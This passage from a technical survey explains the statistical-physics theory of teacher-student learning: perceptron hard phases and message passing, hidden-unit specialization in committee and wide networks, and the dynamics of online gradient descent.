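Above α = 1.245 the data determine the teacher, and a search through all 2^N weight vectors would find it, but such a search is impossible for more than a few dozen weights. Approximate message passing, the best practical method known for this problem, keeps an estimate of every weight and of its uncertainty. In each round it predicts the labels from these estimates, compares the predictions with the true labels, and updates the estimates. A correction term prevents an estimate from reinforcing itself through the examples. Each round takes a few multiplications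 by the data matrix, or on the order of N² operations.

In a large network, two equations predict the algorithm's progress from one round to the next:

s = (α/π) G(R)/√(1−R),

R_new = average over z of tanh(s + √s z).

Here R is the inner product of the estimate with the teacher, divided by N, and G is the function defined above. The signal-to-noise ratio for estimating each weight from the data is s. At α = 1.3, starting from R = 0, the successive values of R are 0.49, 0.62, 0.67 and 0.69. They converge to about 0.73, where the resulting student misclassifies 18% of new inputs. The value R = 1 also solves the equations, but the algorithm does not reach it.

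This is a metastable state, like the one in the magnet. The solutions of the two equations are stationary points of the replica free energy. The optimal error corresponds to its lowest minimum, while message passing stops at the first minimum it reaches from an uninformed start. That minimum disappears only at α = 1.49, and above this load the algorithm recovers the teacher.

In the range between 1.245 and 1.49, called the hard phase, the examples suffice to identify the teacher, but no known efficient algorithm finds it. Zdeborová compares this phase to a supercooled liquid, which remains liquid below its freezing point because crystals fail to form. There is no hard phase when the teacher weights are Gaussian. In this case, the second equation becomes R_new = s/(1+s), the two equations together reproduce the earlier equation for R, and message passing attains the Bayes-optimal error at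 every load.

Lucibello and Malatesta put the upper threshold at 1.492, and Zdeborová puts it at 1.493. Zdeborová also shows a value of 1.63 labelled SST, probably for Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, who describe a metastable spin-glass state that coexists with perfect generalization. The higher value probably marks the end of that state. Replica symmetry does not capture the state, which can trap other algorithms but not message passing.

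### What is proved, and what is only conjectured

*Phase Transitions, Optimal Errors and Optimality of Message-Passing in Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proves the replica result for every model whose output is a function, possibly random, of a single weighted sum of the inputs. Such models include the perceptron, linear regression and compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements.

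Their theorem states that (ln Z)/N, averaged over the data, converges to

max over R of min over s of [ψ(s) + αΨ(R) − sR/2].

The problem with N interacting unknowns reduces to two problems with one unknown each, described by ψ(s) and Ψ(R). In ψ(s), the unknown is one weight, observed through Gaussian noise with signal-to-noise ratio s. In Ψ(R), it is the part of one weighted sum that remains uncertain when the overlap is R. The proof, like the one for the magnet with random fields, interpolates between the full problem and these two.

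The theorem allows any distribution of the teacher's weights with finite variance, and the output function may have jumps. However, the inputs must be independent Gaussian numbers, the outputs must contain at least a little Gaussian noise, and the student must know both the output function and the distribution of the weights. The formula for the Bayes-optimal generalization error follows from the theorem and confirms a result that physicists had conjectured for the perceptron in 1989.

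Barbier and colleagues show that message passing reaches the optimal error for a large range of parameters. In the remaining range, the hard phase, they know of no efficient algorithm that does, but it is still only a conjecture that none exists.

Such an algorithm does exist for a related problem, phase retrieval, in which the teacher outputs w*·ξ without its sign. With real-valued weights, one example per weight determines the teacher up to an overall sign, while message passing needs 1.13 examples per weight. Zdeborová's slides describe 1.13 as the conjectured limit for all efficient algorithms. In 2021 Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna showed that a lattice method solves the noise-free problem efficiently with only N + 1 examples. The method searches for integer relations among the numbers in the data. The number of correct digits it needs in each output grows with N, and noise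 in these digits makes it fail. The perceptron's labels are single bits, so the method does not apply to its hard phase.

The threshold for message passing also does not predict how many examples simpler algorithms need. In phase retrieval simulations reported by Zdeborová, gradient descent needed about 7 examples per weight of the teacher. It needed about 2 when the student had more hidden units than inputs, and therefore many more weights than the task requires.

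### Coupled students

Local search has similar difficulties with the binary perceptron. Simulated annealing changes one weight at a time while the temperature slowly decreases. Catania, Decelle and Seoane (2023) report in *The Copycat Perceptron* that a single student trained this way becomes trapped in metastable states even above α = 1.49, where message passing succeeds.

They studied several students that learn from the same examples and also imitate one another. Each student's energy is the sum of the violations over the examples it gets wrong, so a label missed by a wide margin adds more energy than one missed narrowly. Another term lowers the energy when two students agree on more weights. Replica calculations show that, at positive temperature, this coupling moves the transition to the teacher to smaller α. In simulations, coupled students reached the teacher at loads where a single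 student remained trapped.

The students share one data set, so the coupling adds no information about the teacher, and no number of students can identify it below α = 1.245. The coupling helps because students that must stay close together cannot all fit into a narrow minimum of the landscape, which favours broad regions with many good weight vectors. The dense clusters of solutions for random labels led to the same idea. Catania and colleagues regard their results as evidence for an existing conjecture that annealing with enough coupled copies achieves Bayes-optimal performance.

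### Noisy labels and rules out of reach

If each of the teacher's labels is wrong with probability λ, the Hebb student's component along the teacher shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2λ, while the random components stay the same. The formula for R still holds with α replaced by (1−2λ)²α. With 10% wrong labels, 100 examples therefore give the same R as 64 correctly labeled ones.

A student that fits every label has a larger problem, since it also fits the wrong ones, and beyond some load no weight vector fits them all. The Bayesian treatment shows how much to trust the data. A student that disagrees with E of the labels has a likelihood proportional to [λ/(1−λ)]^E. This is a Boltzmann weight e^(−E/T) with the temperature

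T = 1/ln[(1−λ)/λ],

which is 0.46 for 10% wrong labels and zero for clean ones. A student drawn at this temperature leaves some training errors uncorrected and generalizes better than one that minimizes them. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) used the replica method to examine how thermal noise improves generalization when the examples are noisy.

At this temperature the teacher again looks like a typical student, so q = R and the majority vote has overlap √R. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) found that, as α grows, the ratio of a random student's error to the vote's error approaches √2 with noisy labels, as it does with clean ones.

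Sometimes the student cannot represent the rule exactly. Suppose that the teacher's weights are Gaussian but the student's must be +1 or −1. The best student copies the signs of the teacher's weights. Its overlap with the teacher is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, √(2/π) or about 0.80, so even unlimited data leave an error of about 21%.

*Statistical Mechanics of Learning from Examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) compares rules that the student can represent with rules that it cannot. For rules that it cannot represent, simple approximations, such as averaging Z instead of ln Z, generally predict the wrong shape of the learning curve. A higher training temperature can reduce the generalization error even if every label is correct, because the part of the rule that the student cannot represent acts like noise. There can also be a spin-glass phase, in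 which many different students fit the data about equally well and high energy barriers separate them.

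## Teacher and student networks with hidden units

A single perceptron can only divide its inputs with a plane. The simplest network that does more is the committee machine, in which K perceptrons read the same N inputs and the majority of their votes gives the output:

y = sign[Σ_k sign(w_k·ξ)].

The K perceptrons are the network's hidden units. In a soft committee machine, each hidden unit applies a continuous activation function to its weighted sum, and the output is the sum of the results divided by √K. Common activation functions are sigmoidal (S-shaped) ones, such as tanh or the error function Erf, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teacher and student have the same form, and only the weights into the hidden units are unknown. The load is α = P/(NK), the number of examples per weight.

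### Overlaps and specialization

A student perceptron has one overlap with its teacher, but when both networks have K hidden units, the overlaps form a K×K matrix R_ij = w_i·w*_j/N, with one entry for each pair of a student unit i and a teacher unit j. A second matrix holds the overlaps among the student's own units. For random inputs and large N, the two matrices determine the generalization error.

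Swapping two hidden units does not change the output, so one cannot tell from data which student unit corresponds to which teacher unit. With ten hidden units there are about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Theorists pick one ordering and assume that each student unit has overlap R with its corresponding teacher unit and S with every other teacher unit. The difference Δ = R − S measures specialization. When the number of hidden units K is large, *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* takes S to be of order 1/K, which keeps the student and teacher outputs on the same scale.

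With few examples, Δ is zero and all student units learn the same average of the teacher's units. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the teacher's output has a linear part that depends only on the sum of its weight vectors (N numbers), while the rest depends on all KN weights. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, solved this model for large K with the replica method. Before specialization they find S = 1/K, which makes the sum of the student's weight vectors match the teacher's. The student therefore has the linear part right but has learned nothing about the rest. Its error, half the mean squared difference between the outputs, stays at 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091, for any number of examples below the threshold.

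Past the threshold, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit. Near Δ = 0, the free energy of Afanah and Rosenow contains the term

[1 − α/(2π(T + 0.091))] Δ².

The 1 comes from the entropy lost when the units align, and the second term comes from the better fit to the data. The unspecialized student's error of 0.091 adds to the temperature T like extra noise. As in the uniform magnet, the coefficient changes sign, here at α = 2π(T + 0.091), and Δ grows continuously from zero above this threshold. The threshold is 0.57 examples per weight at T = 0 and 6.9 at T = 1.

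Sigmoidal units such as erf and tanh behave differently because they are odd functions. Beyond the linear part, a small Δ improves the fit only in proportion to Δ³. For large K, the entropy loss is proportional to Δ², so it always exceeds this improvement near Δ = 0. The unspecialized state therefore remains a local minimum, and the student can specialize only discontinuously. For small K, the type of transition depends on K. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* reports a continuous transition for K = 2 and a first-order transition for K ≥ 3, where the unspecialized minimum disappears only at a higher load. In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) found continuous transitions for ReLU at every K and confirmed the contrast with sigmoidal units in Monte Carlo simulations.

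A jump can lead to a hard phase like that of the binary perceptron. *The committee machine* (2018) reports such a phase for approximate message passing when the student knows the distribution of the teacher's weights.

### Training by minimizing a loss

In practice, one usually trains a network by minimizing a loss, such as the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty on large weights. Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) solved this case in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, for networks with general activation functions and many hidden units but far more inputs.

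Besides the unspecialized and specialized solutions, their equations have a memorization solution, in which the student's units differ from one another but do not align with the teacher's. Two students drawn at low temperature for the same data then partly agree on weights unrelated to the teacher. At very low temperature, this solution replaces the unspecialized one below the threshold. It does not occur in Bayes-optimal learning.

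For Erf, Nwemadji and colleagues find a jump at every temperature they examined. For ReLU, they find a continuous transition at moderate temperature but a jump at T = 0, where the loss is fully minimized, whereas Afanah and Rosenow find a continuous transition at every temperature. The models differ in that Afanah and Rosenow fix the length of every weight vector, while Nwemadji and colleagues penalize long ones. T = 0 is also a borderline case in Afanah and Rosenow's formula, because just above the threshold Δ² is proportional to the distance from it, with a constant of proportionality that vanishes as T approaches zero. Both calculations assume replica symmetry without establishing whether it holds.

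Nwemadji and colleagues compared their theory with simulations of networks with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs. They used gradient descent with and without added noise. The noisy version samples the Boltzmann distribution if it runs long enough. The theory for large K described these small networks well. With noise-free labels, the Bayes-optimal error vanishes at α = 1, where there are as many equations as unknown weights. Gradient descent from a random start specialized only at about α = 2.3 for ReLU and 2.5 for Erf, a higher α than the calculated transition for minimizing the loss.

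The best penalty on large weights depends on the phase. With slightly noisy labels and Erf units, a penalty weaker than the one that matches the teacher's weight distribution leaves the transition at α = 1 but increases the error before it. A stronger penalty moves the transition to higher loads, and at any given load, a strong enough penalty prevents specialization.

### Six classes of solvable networks

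Practical networks have many hidden units and often several layers. In *Neural networks*, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) still described teachers and students with several layers of proportional width as a major challenge for statistical physics. *Statistical physics of deep learning* sorts analysable fully connected networks into six classes. Below, d is the number of inputs, k the number of hidden units in a layer and n the number of examples.

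| Class | What makes it tractable | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | k stays fixed as d grows | The output depends on only a few directions in the input |
| Kernel-like | The inner weights stay at their random values | The hidden units do not adapt to the task |
| Deep linear | The activation functions are linear | The network can compute only linear functions |
| Quadratic | One wide hidden layer with activation x² | The student cannot recover the teacher's weights |
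| Few data | n grows only in proportion to d | The network does no better than a linear model |
| Full case | k grows as d, and n as d² | None of these, but the calculation is much harder |

Kernel methods compute a fixed set of functions of the input and learn only how to weight them. The random feature model does this because its inner weights are random and never change. A trainable network approaches the same behaviour when its width k far exceeds the number of examples. Fitting the data then changes each inner weight so little that the hidden units effectively keep their initial form. In Bayesian learning the limit is a Gaussian process, and in gradient descent it is the neural tangent kernel. Both limits assume the usual output weights of order 1/√k. If the output weights are of order 1/k instead, the hidden units adapt even at infinite width, and the kernel depends on the data.

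A general cubic polynomial in 150 inputs has over 560,000 coefficients. For a teacher with 75 hidden units, 11,250 inner weights determine all of these coefficients and those of the higher-degree terms. A student that finds the hidden units can therefore learn the function from far fewer examples than a method with fixed features, which has to estimate the coefficients separately.

In quadratic networks with equal output weights, the student can learn the matrix WᵀW, where W contains the inner weights, but no data set identifies the individual hidden units. The network's output depends on W only through WᵀW, which stays exactly the same if one replaces the hidden units with rotated combinations of them.

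### The calculation for wide networks

In the full case with one hidden layer, the teacher computes

F(x) = (1/√k) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x/√d),

where σ is the activation function and the output weights vᵢ are called readouts. The ratios k/d and n/d² stay fixed as all three numbers grow, so there are a fixed number of examples per weight. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors and the teacher's weights are random too, although one test in the paper uses images of handwritten digits that a random teacher labels. The student has the teacher's architecture and knows the distributions of the weights and the label noise. The theory describes the student after learning, and says nothing about how training proceeds.

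There are only k readouts but kd inner weights, so giving the readouts to the student does not change the optimal error in the large-size limit. The paper then assumes that the outputs of the teacher and several independent students on the same new input are jointly Gaussian. In a test with 300 inputs, the moment generating function predicted from this assumption differed from the measured one by 1.5% on average.

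Under this assumption, only the covariance between the outputs of two networks matters. The calculation expands σ in Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian inputs, with coefficient μ_ℓ for degree ℓ. For two networks with the same readouts and inner weights w and w′, the covariance is

Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) R_ℓ, with R_ℓ = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ (wᵢ·w′ⱼ/d)^ℓ.

The calculation has to reduce this infinite family of overlaps. If each student unit can align with at most one teacher unit, the overlaps between all other pairs are of order 1/√d. There are about k² such pairs, so they contribute at most about d^(1−ℓ/2) to R_ℓ, which vanishes for ℓ ≥ 3. For these ℓ, only Q(v) remains, the overlap of matched units with readout v. The linear overlap R₁ equals 1, because about d² examples easily determine the d numbers in the linear part.

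Only R₂ is difficult to handle, because it depends on a d × d matrix built from all the hidden units, and nobody can directly count the weights that give this matrix a particular value. The paper replaces the distribution of these matrices with a simpler one that has the same second moment, then evaluates the count with a known integral over rotations.

This replacement may not be exact. For the activation x² with Gaussian weights, a rigorous solution has no specialization, but the new formula seems to predict specialization when the network is narrower than the input. The two free energies differ by at most about 1%, so numerical error could explain the disagreement. If σ has no quadratic term, as with tanh, the calculation does not need the replacement. The paper conjectures that the result for one hidden layer is then exact and gives a partial proof.

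### Strong units first

With few examples, the student learns the linear part of the teacher's function and as much of the quadratic part as it can, without identifying any of the teacher's hidden units. The paper calls this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's inner weights are Gaussian or ±1. With a tanh activation, there is no quadratic part, and the error stays constant until specialization begins.

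The readouts determine which units specialize first. If all the readouts are equal, the units specialize together. The paper also examined readouts with two strengths, one three times the other. The units with the stronger readouts align first, and with tanh activations the others follow only at about 10 examples per weight. Gaussian readouts give a continuous range of strengths and a series of transitions.

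Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derived a criterion for a single unit. They consider activations without a quadratic term and scale the readouts so that their squares add up to 1. Unit i then has the signal-to-noise ratio

λᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ²/(label noise variance + ε),

where ε is the student's current error, so whatever the student has not yet learned about the other units counts as noise. The unit's overlap q with the teacher maximizes

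λᵢ g(q) + q + ln(1−q),

where g(q) collects the terms of degree three and higher. If σ has only a cubic term, scaled so that g(q) = q³, the maximum jumps from q = 0 to about 0.65 at λᵢ = 1.46. For small q the last two terms are close to −q²/2, which outweighs q³, so q = 0 remains a local maximum however large λᵢ becomes. The derivation is not rigorous, but Monte Carlo simulations with a few hundred inputs or fewer agree with it.

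The criterion also suggests how wide a student should be. If the readouts fall as 1/i, the number of learnable units grows as √(n/d), and the optimal error falls as 1/√n until the student has learned every unit, and then as 1/n. Nguyen and Barbier trained students with ADAM, a widely used variant of gradient descent, on a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. At two examples per weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than a full-width one, because the extra units fitted noise. Students with about as many units as the predicted number of learnable units came close to the optimal rates.

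### Deeper teachers

*Statistical physics of deep learning* finds that in networks with two hidden layers, learning starts in the first. In the equations, the second layer's overlap is multiplied by a function of the first layer's overlap that is zero until the first layer specializes. For tanh units, Gaussian readouts and layers half as wide as the input, the second layer begins to align at about 3.7 examples per weight, after the first. The student can also learn part of the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix individually.

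Learning is uneven within the layers too. Even when all readouts are equal, the random weights of the second layer make some first-layer units influence the output more than others, and the most influential units have the largest overlaps. In the second layer, alignment starts in the weights that connect influential first-layer units to second-layer units with strong readouts, then spreads to the other weights. Simulations with 200 inputs show the same pattern.

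The order in which the layers align depends on the readouts. In Nguyen and Barbier's extension to two hidden layers with unequal readouts, the first layer and the strongest units of the second align in a single jump.

For three or more hidden layers, the theory covers only activation functions without a linear or quadratic term, which excludes the standard ones. The paper uses tanh with its linear part removed. All layers then specialize at the same load, but the overlap decreases from each layer to the next. Deeper teachers also need more examples per weight before specialization begins. The numerical evidence is more limited than for shallower networks. The three-layer simulations used only 50 inputs, and only 30 for two of the points, because the sampler did not move from its starting point in larger networks.

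### Comparison with random features and kernels

The paper tested the theory for one hidden layer on networks with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and Gaussian readouts, using both ReLU and tanh. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampled the student's weights from the posterior by simulating them as particles moving in an energy landscape. The student's errors on 100,000 new inputs closely followed the predicted curves.

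The random feature model in the comparison had 33,750 fixed features, about three times as many as the network has weights, and a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The optimally trained network still had a lower error than both this model and a spectral message-passing algorithm that, according to the paper, performs as well as the best regularized kernel. The network's advantage comes from specialization, which fixed features do not allow.

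However, the Monte Carlo runs started close to the teacher's weights, so they measure the lowest error achievable with the data, not the error a student could reach without knowing those weights.

### Where training gets stuck

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo started at random quickly reaches the error of the universal phase and stays there, even when the specialized state has lower free energy. The time to escape grows exponentially with d when the readouts are equal or take a few discrete values. When the inner weights are ±1, the simulations specialized only if they started near the teacher. The universal state is metastable, like the state that traps message passing in the hard phase of the perceptron.

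ADAM gets stuck in much the same way. With tanh it stops at the universal error, and with ReLU at twice that value. The universal error is the error of an average over many random samples of the weights, and a single sample is expected to have twice that error. Averaging the outputs of s samples gives (s+1)/s times the universal error. A student with 500 hidden units, trained on a teacher with 100, performed like an average of five samples, which suggests that its extra units act like several students whose outputs are averaged. Its error was therefore closer to the universal value, but it did not specialize either.

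Gaussian readouts seem to make learning easier, and the simulations show no clear sign of an exponential slowdown. The paper calls these tests inconclusive. In Nguyen and Barbier's formula, q = 0 is a local maximum for strong units too, so the slowdown might appear only in larger networks.

With two hidden layers and equal readouts, Monte Carlo goes beyond the universal state and stops in a state where the first layer has specialized but the second has not. Its error there matches the theory's prediction for that state. ADAM remains at the universal error in the same setting, and the paper does not explain why it misses the better state.

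## Gradient descent on a stream of examples

In online learning, the student takes one gradient step on each example and then discards it. Physicists can calculate the whole course of this training, including how long the student takes to leave the unspecialized state, which the equilibrium calculations for networks with hidden units do not show. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, point out that online learning is close to current practice for large language models, which see most of their training inputs only once or twice.

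### Why the overlaps follow closed equations

An input ξ with N independent Gaussian components affects a student unit only through the weighted sum λᵢ = wᵢ·ξ/√N, called the unit's local field. The local fields of the teacher's units are ρₙ = w*ₙ·ξ/√N. Because ξ is a new example, the student's current weights are independent of it, and all these fields are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are again the overlaps R_in between student and teacher units, Q_ik among student units, and the fixed overlaps among teacher units.

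The average change in each overlap per step therefore depends only on the current overlaps, not on the individual weights. Each step changes an overlap by order 1/N, so a noticeable change takes on the order of N examples. Over that many examples, the random part averages out. In the limit of large N, the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations, with time variable α, here the number of examples seen so far divided by N.

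Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved this for a fixed number of hidden units. On average, the overlaps deviate from the solution of the equations by at most a constant times 1/√N, up to any fixed α. The theorem requires a bounded activation function with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers the error function but not ReLU. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, derived analytical results for ReLU students at any learning rate.

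### One linear unit

The simplest case is a student with one linear unit and output λ. Its teacher has output ρ plus noise of variance σ², and |w*|² = N. With learning rate η, each example changes the weights by

−(η/√N)(λ − ρ − noise) ξ.

Let D = |w − w*|²/N. The difference λ − ρ is Gaussian with variance D, so the generalization error ε, half the mean squared difference between the noise-free outputs, is D/2. Expanding the square after one step gives a change in D of

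(1/N)[−2η(λ−ρ)(λ−ρ−noise) + η²(λ−ρ−noise)²],

because |ξ|²/N is close to 1. Averaging over the input and the noise, and dividing by 2, leads to

dε/dα = −η(2−η) ε + η²σ²/2.

Take η = 0.5, σ² = 0.06 and a student that starts with zero weights, so that ε = 0.5. The equation becomes dε/dα = −0.75ε + 0.0075, with the solution

ε(α) = 0.01 + 0.49 e^(−0.75α).

The error is 0.24 at α = 1, 0.12 at α = 2 and 0.034 at α = 4. It levels off at 0.01 rather than zero because every new example adds new noise. At η = 1.5 the error decays at the same rate but levels off at 0.09.

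Each step multiplies the student's error on the current example by 1 − η. At η = 1 the student fits each example exactly, and without noise ε decays fastest, as e^(−α). At η = 2 each step only reverses the sign of the error on the current example. The decay rate of ε is then zero, so any noise makes ε grow without limit. Above η = 2, ε grows exponentially even without noise.

Without noise, a student that kept the examples could find the teacher exactly at α = 1. The online student, which discards them, still has an error of 0.18 at that point, even with the best learning rate.

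### Three stages of training

*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) solves the equations for soft committee machines with K student units and M teacher units. The activation function is g(x) = erf(x/√2), and the output is the plain sum over the units. Let δᵢ be g′(λᵢ) times the difference between the teacher's and the student's outputs. Then

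dR_in/dα = η ⟨δᵢρₙ⟩,

dQ_ik/dα = η ⟨δᵢλₖ + δₖλᵢ⟩ + η² ⟨δᵢδₖ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over new inputs. For this activation function, the averages are explicit functions of the overlaps. With K = M = 3, there are 15 equations.

Saad and Solla integrated these equations for a teacher whose weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. At first the error falls quickly, as all student units move towards the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. The error then reaches a plateau, where every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. For small η this overlap is 1/√(K(2K−1)). For K = 3, the overlap is 0.26 and the error is 0.0203, which is 96% below the error of 0.5 for a student with zero weights, even though the student does not yet distinguish between the teacher's units. In the last stage each student unit specializes in one teacher unit, and the error decays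 exponentially to zero.

A student with fewer units than the teacher goes through similar stages, but its final error stays above zero. For large K this error is about 0.0075 for each missing unit. If some teacher units matter more than others, the student leaves the plateau in several steps, starting with the most important units.

### The length of the plateau

The plateau is an unstable stationary point of the equations. If a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit is slightly larger than its overlaps with the others, the difference grows as e^(ηα/τ), with

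τ = (π/2K)(2K−1)^(1/2)(2K+1)^(3/2).

This is 21.7 for K = 3 and about 2πK for large K. Because the growth is exponential, the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the initial asymmetry. Saad and Solla started with overlaps below 10⁻¹². At η = 0.1, a difference of 10⁻¹² takes about 5,500 examples per input component to grow to 0.1, while a difference of 10⁻³ takes about 1,000. In a network with random initial weights, the differences are of order 1/√N, so the plateau length grows in proportion to ln N. At equilibrium, by contrast, the onset of specialization depends only on the load. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), students with 10 and with a million hidden units have the same learning curve beyond the load at which specialization begins.

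A higher learning rate shortens the plateau, but above about 5.4/(K + 0.34), or 1.6 for K = 3, the student can no longer converge to zero error. If the learning rate stays at a fixed fraction of this limit, the plateau lengthens roughly as K², because the limit falls as 1/K and τ grows as K.

Other update rules can avoid much of the delay. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* derives a rule that lowers the average error as much as possible with each example, which greatly shortens the plateau. Natural gradient descent, which accounts for how strongly each weight change affects the output, has no plateau at low learning rates. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) finds that the plateau's length also depends on the inputs' covariance.

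### Students larger than their teacher

Goldt and colleagues studied a student with L = K − M more hidden units than the teacher. Without noise, the student can still learn the teacher perfectly. With noisy labels, its final error depends on which of its layers are trained and on the activation function.

Suppose first that only the first layer learns and all output weights are fixed at 1. For error-function units and small η, the final error is

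(ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3).

M of the student's units each specialize in a teacher unit. The other L units have nothing to learn but still respond to noise in the labels, and each adds more error than a specialized unit. Doubling the student from M to 2M units raises the final error by a factor of 2.7. For linear units, the final error is ησ²K/(4 − 2ηK), so learning diverges at η = 2/K. Setting K = 1 gives the result derived above. In experiments with ReLU units, the error also increased in proportion to L. Goldt and colleagues found the same dependence on L when they replaced the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits, and penalizing large weights did not help.

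If both layers learn, extra error-function units reduce the final error. In one run with K = 5 and M = 2, two student units copied one teacher unit and three copied the other. The output weights within each group added up to the teacher's output weight, so the student averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher unit. For M = 1 and small η, the final error falls as 1/K. Large students do not always reach this kind of solution, because they can stay for a long time on a plateau where their units are unevenly divided among the teacher's. For linear and ReLU units, the final error stayed constant as K increased.

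Extra units can also help without training the second layer. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, fixed the output weights at √M/K and the teacher's at 1/√M. All student units then learned, and with noisy labels the final error again fell roughly as 1/K. The table summarizes how the final error changes as the student grows:

| What the student trains | Error-function units | Linear units | ReLU units |
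|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, output weights 1 | Increases | Increases | Increases |
| First layer, output weights proportional to 1/K | Decreases | Decreases | No result |
| Both layers | Decreases | Constant | Constant |

For linear units, the solution with output weights of 1/K is also a stationary point when both layers learn. Gradient descent from small random weights finds a different solution with a higher error.

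The smaller output weights reduce the effective learning rate by a factor of K, so the plateau lengthens in proportion to K. Even without noise, the error of an oversized student eventually falls as 1/α² instead of exponentially. If two student units share one teacher unit, they can move by equal and opposite amounts x without changing the output to first order. The remaining change in the output is of order x², so the error is of order x⁴. Richert and colleagues found that x shrinks only as 1/√α, which gives the 1/α² decay.

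### How long the first alignment takes

On Saad and Solla's plateau, the student already has sizeable overlaps with the teacher. Some targets delay even this first alignment, by an amount that depends on the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials. For one teacher unit with field z, the first polynomials after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient in this expansion. It is 1 for tanh(z) and 2 for z². It is 3 for z³ − 3z because this function is uncorrelated with z and z².

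A student unit with random initial weights has an overlap m of about 1/√N with the teacher. If its weight vector keeps a fixed length, one example changes m on average by about

(η/N)(a m^(k−1) − bη m),

where a and b are positive constants. The first term is the pull towards the teacher, which is very weak for small m if k is large. The second term comes from noise in the gradient, which adds random components to the weight vector. Rescaling the vector to its fixed length then shrinks m.

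For k ≥ 3, the pull exceeds the shrinkage at the start only if η is below about m^(k−2), or N^(−(k−2)/2). With η near this limit, m needs about (N/η) m^(−(k−2)) examples to become large, or N^(k−1). Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved this law in 2021, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 1 and k = 2, about N examples suffice, also up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, a target with k = 3 requires on the order of a million examples, and one with k = 4 requires on the order of a billion.

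If the target depends on several directions, learning one can make the next easier to find. For example, the target z₁ + z₁z₂ has no linear term in z₂, but once the student has learned z₁, the product z₁z₂ is linear in z₂. The learning time depends on the largest jump in degree from one step to the next, which Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call the leap exponent.

### Using examples again

These laws do not apply to students that reuse examples. The first gradient step on an example with input ξ and label y adds a multiple of yξ to the student's weights. When the example is used again, its local field contains an additional term proportional to y. The field is no longer independent of the label, so the second gradient contains nonlinear functions of y, such as y².

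Reusing examples can help the student. For the target z³ − 3z, the squared label is correlated with z² − 1, although the label itself is not. In effect, the information exponent drops from 3 to 2, so about N examples, up to logarithms, could be enough instead of N². According to Zhou and colleagues, two groups showed that reuse lets two-layer networks overcome information exponents above 2. Before that, researchers had expected the online laws to hold for reused data too. A later measure, the generative exponent, accounts for transformations of the label. Zhou and colleagues leave open how reuse changes the time to specialization in wide networks.

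Reusing examples also makes the theory harder. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, studied training sets whose size is proportional to N. The local fields are then no longer Gaussian, and the training set acts as quenched disorder, so a few overlaps are not enough to describe the dynamics. Gabrié and colleagues note that theorists handle repeated passes with dynamical mean-field theory, whose equations are much more complicated. Andrea Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani have derived such equations for wide two-layer students, but only for teachers with at most a few units.

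### Wide networks

If the number of hidden units k grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, the number of overlaps also diverges. Zhou and colleagues therefore follow the distribution of the overlaps. Before specialization, the student–teacher overlaps are approximately Gaussian, and equations for their low-order averages predict the error. The student learns the linear part of the teacher's function after about d/η examples and any quadratic part after about d²/η.

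Specialization depends on the lowest degree r ≥ 3 in the Hermite expansion of the activation function, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. At a fixed learning rate, the estimated number of examples before specialization grows as

k^(1+r/2)/(log k)^((r−2)/2).

In simulations with up to 560 inputs and hidden units, the measured times followed this formula. For ReLU, it predicts that doubling both from 280 to 560 multiplies the number of examples needed by about seven. In much larger networks, the noise should require a lower learning rate, and the estimate becomes k^r/(log k)^(r−2). This is about k times the number for a single teacher unit with information exponent r, because each student unit has to align with one of many teacher units. A network has only about k² weights, so online learning needs more examples per weight as the network grows, whereas a fixed number per weight is enough at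 equilibrium.

Learning the linear and quadratic parts first speeds up the student's specialization, because these parts then keep its weights close to a restricted set where gradient noise is less harmful. For ReLU, this raises the admissible learning rate by a factor of about 75. The calculation assumes that the weights stay exactly on this set, and Zhou and colleagues support this assumption by measuring how the overlaps fluctuate.

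A ReLU student may never reach zero error. Apart from its linear part, ReLU is an even function, so a student unit can align with a teacher unit's weights or with their negative. If the output weights are fixed, units that align with the negative remain that way. Students with tanh units end up correctly aligned.

### Convolutions and attention

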